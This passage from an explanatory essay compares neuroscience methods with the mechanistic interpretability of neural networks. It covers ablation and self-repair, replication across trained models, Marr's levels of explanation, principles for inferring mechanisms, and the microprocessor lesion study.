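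Artificial units that output zero when their summed input is negative meet the first condition, and training penalties on large weights or activations resemble the second. Values in the residual stream, the network's running total, can be negative, so the argument does not support expecting any single coordinate to have its own meaning. Researchers therefore have more reason to examine single neurons in some layers than single coordinates of the residual stream.

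Whittington and Dorrell also show how single neurons can reveal which algorithm a network has learned. In their example, a small network has to sort four points into two classes. In two dimensions, each class occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them, but a third coordinate separates them by an adjustable distance. When that distance is large, the network uses the third coordinate and needs only two neurons. When it is small, the network uses one neuron for each point.

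Population analysis can hide a difference of this kind. Researchers think place cells and grid cells serve different purposes, but according to Whittington and Dorrell, the main dimensions of the two populations' activity look very similar as a rodent explores an arena. They acknowledge that other population analyses would separate the two, and that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Most of their evidence comes from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, whereas in vision researchers often don't know the algorithm, or even the task.

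### Recovery without learning

When removing a component from a network has no effect, the explanation may be self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss within the same run. It can't be slow recovery, because the network's weights don't change in use. Neuroscientists compare tests done immediately after damage with tests done weeks later, so the corresponding comparison in a network is between earlier and later layers.

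Suppose an attention head adds 2 to a token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5. The researcher can remove it again while holding every later component at its output from the undamaged run. Apart from the effect of normalisation, the score then falls by the full 2, so the later components must have made up 1.5 the first time. Releasing them one at a time would help identify which ones did. Researchers could not have run this test on the monkeys that compensated for the loss of LIP.

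Recovery can take longer when a model writes a long answer, because the model reads the tokens it has already written before choosing the next one. A damaged model might make a mistake in one line of a calculation and correct it in the next, without any change to its weights. A researcher who scored only the final answer would miss the effect of the damage. Scoring the first affected token as well would avoid this.

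If someone retrains the damaged model, slow recovery becomes a possible explanation again. Retraining tests whether the network can learn to do without the component, which is close to what Ay and Krakauer call exclusion dependence. The test doesn't show how much the component contributed before its removal.

### One model or many

Neuroscientists compared many crabs and lobsters to find out how much the animals' stomach circuits can vary. Copies of a released model are identical, so comparing them can't reveal such variation. Olah counts the sameness of the copies as an advantage because everyone who studies the image-recognition network InceptionV1 can examine the same car detector, unit 447 in layer 4c, whereas a neuroscientist soon loses access to a particular neuron. But a finding about the car detector may be an accident of one training run.

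To find out, researchers have to train more networks, and even complete agreement among a few of them is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose ten separately trained networks all carry a digit by the same method. If only 74% of such networks used that method, all ten in a sample would still use it about 5% of the time. Retraining the largest models is also too expensive for most researchers, and small models may differ from large ones, as they did in how well they compensated for lost heads.

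Sometimes, though, researchers need to explain only one model. A neuroscientist seldom wants to explain just one mouse, but millions of people may use one language model, so an explanation of it is valuable even if no other network works the same way. Researchers still have to compare many inputs, because a cause identified with one set of inputs may not generalise to others, as He and colleagues warn.

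### Explaining the computation

A survey by He and colleagues is organised around three levels of explanation proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr, which it illustrates with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits and carry from one column to the next, or it might use binary numbers. At the implementation level, gears or silicon chips could perform the steps. An explanation at either of the first two levels can apply to many networks, even if their units have nothing else in common.

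Such an explanation makes precise predictions. Suppose a researcher thinks a model works out 2 + 3 + 4 by adding 2 and 3 first. The researcher can run the model on 6 + 1 + 4, copy the activity that supposedly represents the sum of 6 and 1, and insert it into the run on 2 + 3 + 4. The answer should change from 9 to 11. If it changes to something else, the activity matters but the explanation is probably wrong.

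This method is harder to use when nobody knows what computation to look for. Unlike a brain's objective, a network's training objective is known because its developers choose it, but the network may learn something different. The networks that relied on texture, for example, had been trained on labelled objects. He and colleagues also cite research on simple ciphers, which suggests treating a language model as a predictor of probable text instead of searching it for an abstract decoding circuit. If that is right, the model should make more mistakes when the correct answer is an improbable sentence.

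The levels can also be hard to separate. One researcher might say that an image network recognises objects with an algorithm that uses texture, while another might say that its computation is to recognise textures. Both descriptions can be justified, according to He and colleagues. They also suggest that the line between algorithm and implementation may be less clear in artificial networks than in brains, because simpler units offer fewer ways to carry out the same algorithm.

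Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one correct set of parts. Their main example is feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder may find a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the researchers' choices. Researchers often treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the real one. They argue that the best way to divide a network depends on whether the goal is to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

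Their argument fits diffuse causation well, because a group of units may share a role that none of them has individually. But a researcher who divides the model into broad features still has to predict what happens when one of them changes, and some divisions will allow better predictions than others.

### From a finding to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues draw on the history of both fields to propose five principles for inferring mechanisms. All five rest on a preliminary principle that every inference depends on how the researcher made the measurement, including what kind of ablation they used and how they scored the damage.

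Each principle concerns a different way a finding can fall short of an explanation. The table applies the principles to the heads that seemed to carry a 1 in the addition example.

| Principle | Question about the heads |
|---|---|
| Treat the object of explanation as a hypothesis | Are heads the right parts to study, or does a direction shared by many components explain more? |
| Distinguish information that is present from information in use | If a decoder can read the carried 1 from the heads, does any later component use it? |
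| Distinguish causal relevance from causal role | Do the heads work out the carry or only pass it on? |
| Distinguish roles from their organisation | If two groups of heads hold the carry, does either group depend on the other? |
| Look for what stays the same | Does the explanation hold for other inputs, models and training runs? |

Hu and colleagues illustrate the fourth principle with the mice that planned a lick. Researchers had to compare the effects of silencing one hemisphere and silencing both to learn how the two were organised.

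In the songbird experiment, silencing Nif made it look more important for song than the lesions did, whereas self-repair, which Hu and colleagues use to illustrate the third principle, makes a component look less important than it is. Zeroing a steady signal that other components rely on is a closer artificial equivalent of the songbird result than self-repair is. Researchers therefore have to guard against both errors, and correcting only for self-repair could make them overestimate a component's importance even more.

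The principles are more useful for identifying what a result leaves open than for deciding when there is enough evidence. Hu and colleagues don't specify how many training runs or kinds of intervention an explanation should survive. They present the process as recursive, so an answer about organisation may lead the researcher to reconsider whether heads were the right parts to study.

### The microprocessor test

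*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), a well-known criticism of neuroscience's methods, applied them to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles that engineers fully understand. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and tested whether the chip could still start each game after losing a single transistor.

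Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 had no effect when removed, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped only one or two. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is dedicated to Donkey Kong because removing it stops only that game.

Other methods were also misleading. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose switching was strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none was directly involved in setting it. They also reduced the whole chip's activity to six dimensions, some of which matched its clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real and important variables, but finding them did not reveal how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to the unit that adds them.

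Jonas and Kording see little reason to think the same methods would be more meaningful when applied to brains. Neuroscience's record partly supports their criticism. The population vector predicts reaches but does not explain how the brain produces them, and years of research on LIP have not settled what it contributes to a decision. Ba (2025) writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that a mechanistic theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive", despite a decade of major advances in recording.

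Researchers may also not notice when they have failed. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, warns that complex systems are "easy to find stories in", and that a satisfying story can be false. Lindsay also reports a more radical position, that neuroscientists should largely give up looking for compact descriptions of how a brain computes and instead describe its architecture, the objectives it learns to meet and the rules by which it learns. If this is right, some outputs with many weak causes may have no simple explanation.

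### What the chip leaves out

One reply is that a processor is not degenerate in the way brains are. Removing a single transistor stopped every game in 44% of cases, whereas removing a few random components from Oskin's language model almost never changed its prediction. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how degeneracy forced researchers to accept that no area may be both necessary and sufficient for a given function. Removing parts one at a time therefore identifies far too many parts as important on the chip, where so many operations depend on one another, and too few in a brain or language model, where other parts can compensate.

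This reply weakens the comparison, but it doesn't make the single-removal test more reliable, because degeneracy makes removals harder to interpret. Jonas and Kording themselves noted that biological systems are more redundant and robust than a processor. The reply gives more support to the use of population variables. Adding up neurons' activity makes sense if a muscle responds to the sum, but few parts of a processor respond to the summed activity of many transistors.

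*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, contrasts how computers, brains and trained networks came about. Engineers keep the levels of a computer separate so that a programmer can write a game without thinking about transistors. Correlating a transistor's activity with the game is therefore almost pointless. Brains and trained networks develop through many small adjustments that improve the behaviour of the whole, which may be why researchers find face-selective areas in brains and steerable features in networks. The essay presents this explanation as a guess, and says that nobody can yet explain a brain or a language model as thoroughly as an engineer can explain a chip.

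Lindsay similarly considers artificial networks a better test of neuroscience's methods than a microprocessor, because their units add up weighted inputs as neurons do. Lindsay also sees an advantage in not knowing how a network works beforehand, since researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it. Without a known answer, they can check an explanation by using it to predict the results of new experiments. Lindsay expects that some description of a network will be shorter than a list of all its weights, and would regard repeated failure to find one as an important result.

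According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays? (part 1)* (2026), Olah argued to neuroscientists at a 2026 conference that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand brains either. The writer agreed, but thought the talk was poorly received by an audience more interested in animals than in artificial intelligence.

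The chip experiment also tested few of the methods in this section's first table. Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a game started, not what went wrong. They removed transistors completely, one at a time, and identified population variables without changing those variables. If they had made the chip add numbers and removed the transistors that carry a digit, its wrong answers might have revealed what those transistors did. They acknowledge this, suggesting that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

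Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret the result as a failure of removing parts one at a time and recommend removing several together instead. This might not have helped much on the chip. Suppose no game can start unless all of the 1,560 transistors are present. The Shapley method would then give them equal credit, so it couldn't distinguish a transistor in the clock from one in an adder. Removing parts together is much more useful when they can replace one another than when each is indispensable.

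*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the chip study lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which computations. This fits Whittington and Dorrell's observation that many of neuroscience's best explanations concern simple, well-defined algorithms, such as keeping track of direction by adding up turns. Vision and language have no such precise description. Interpretability researchers may therefore make more progress with arithmetic or character counting than with open-ended conversation. Ba similarly recommends puzzles and games, whose rules limit the possible algorithms.

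Jonas and Kording mention a demanding standard for understanding part of a system, which is to describe it accurately enough that a synthetic component could replace it. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* reports that in 2021 Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large part of an artificial network from scratch and inserted it into the model. If causation is so diffuse that an output survives the loss of any single component, it would also survive a replacement that did nothing, so the synthetic version has to replace the whole group of components that contribute to the output.
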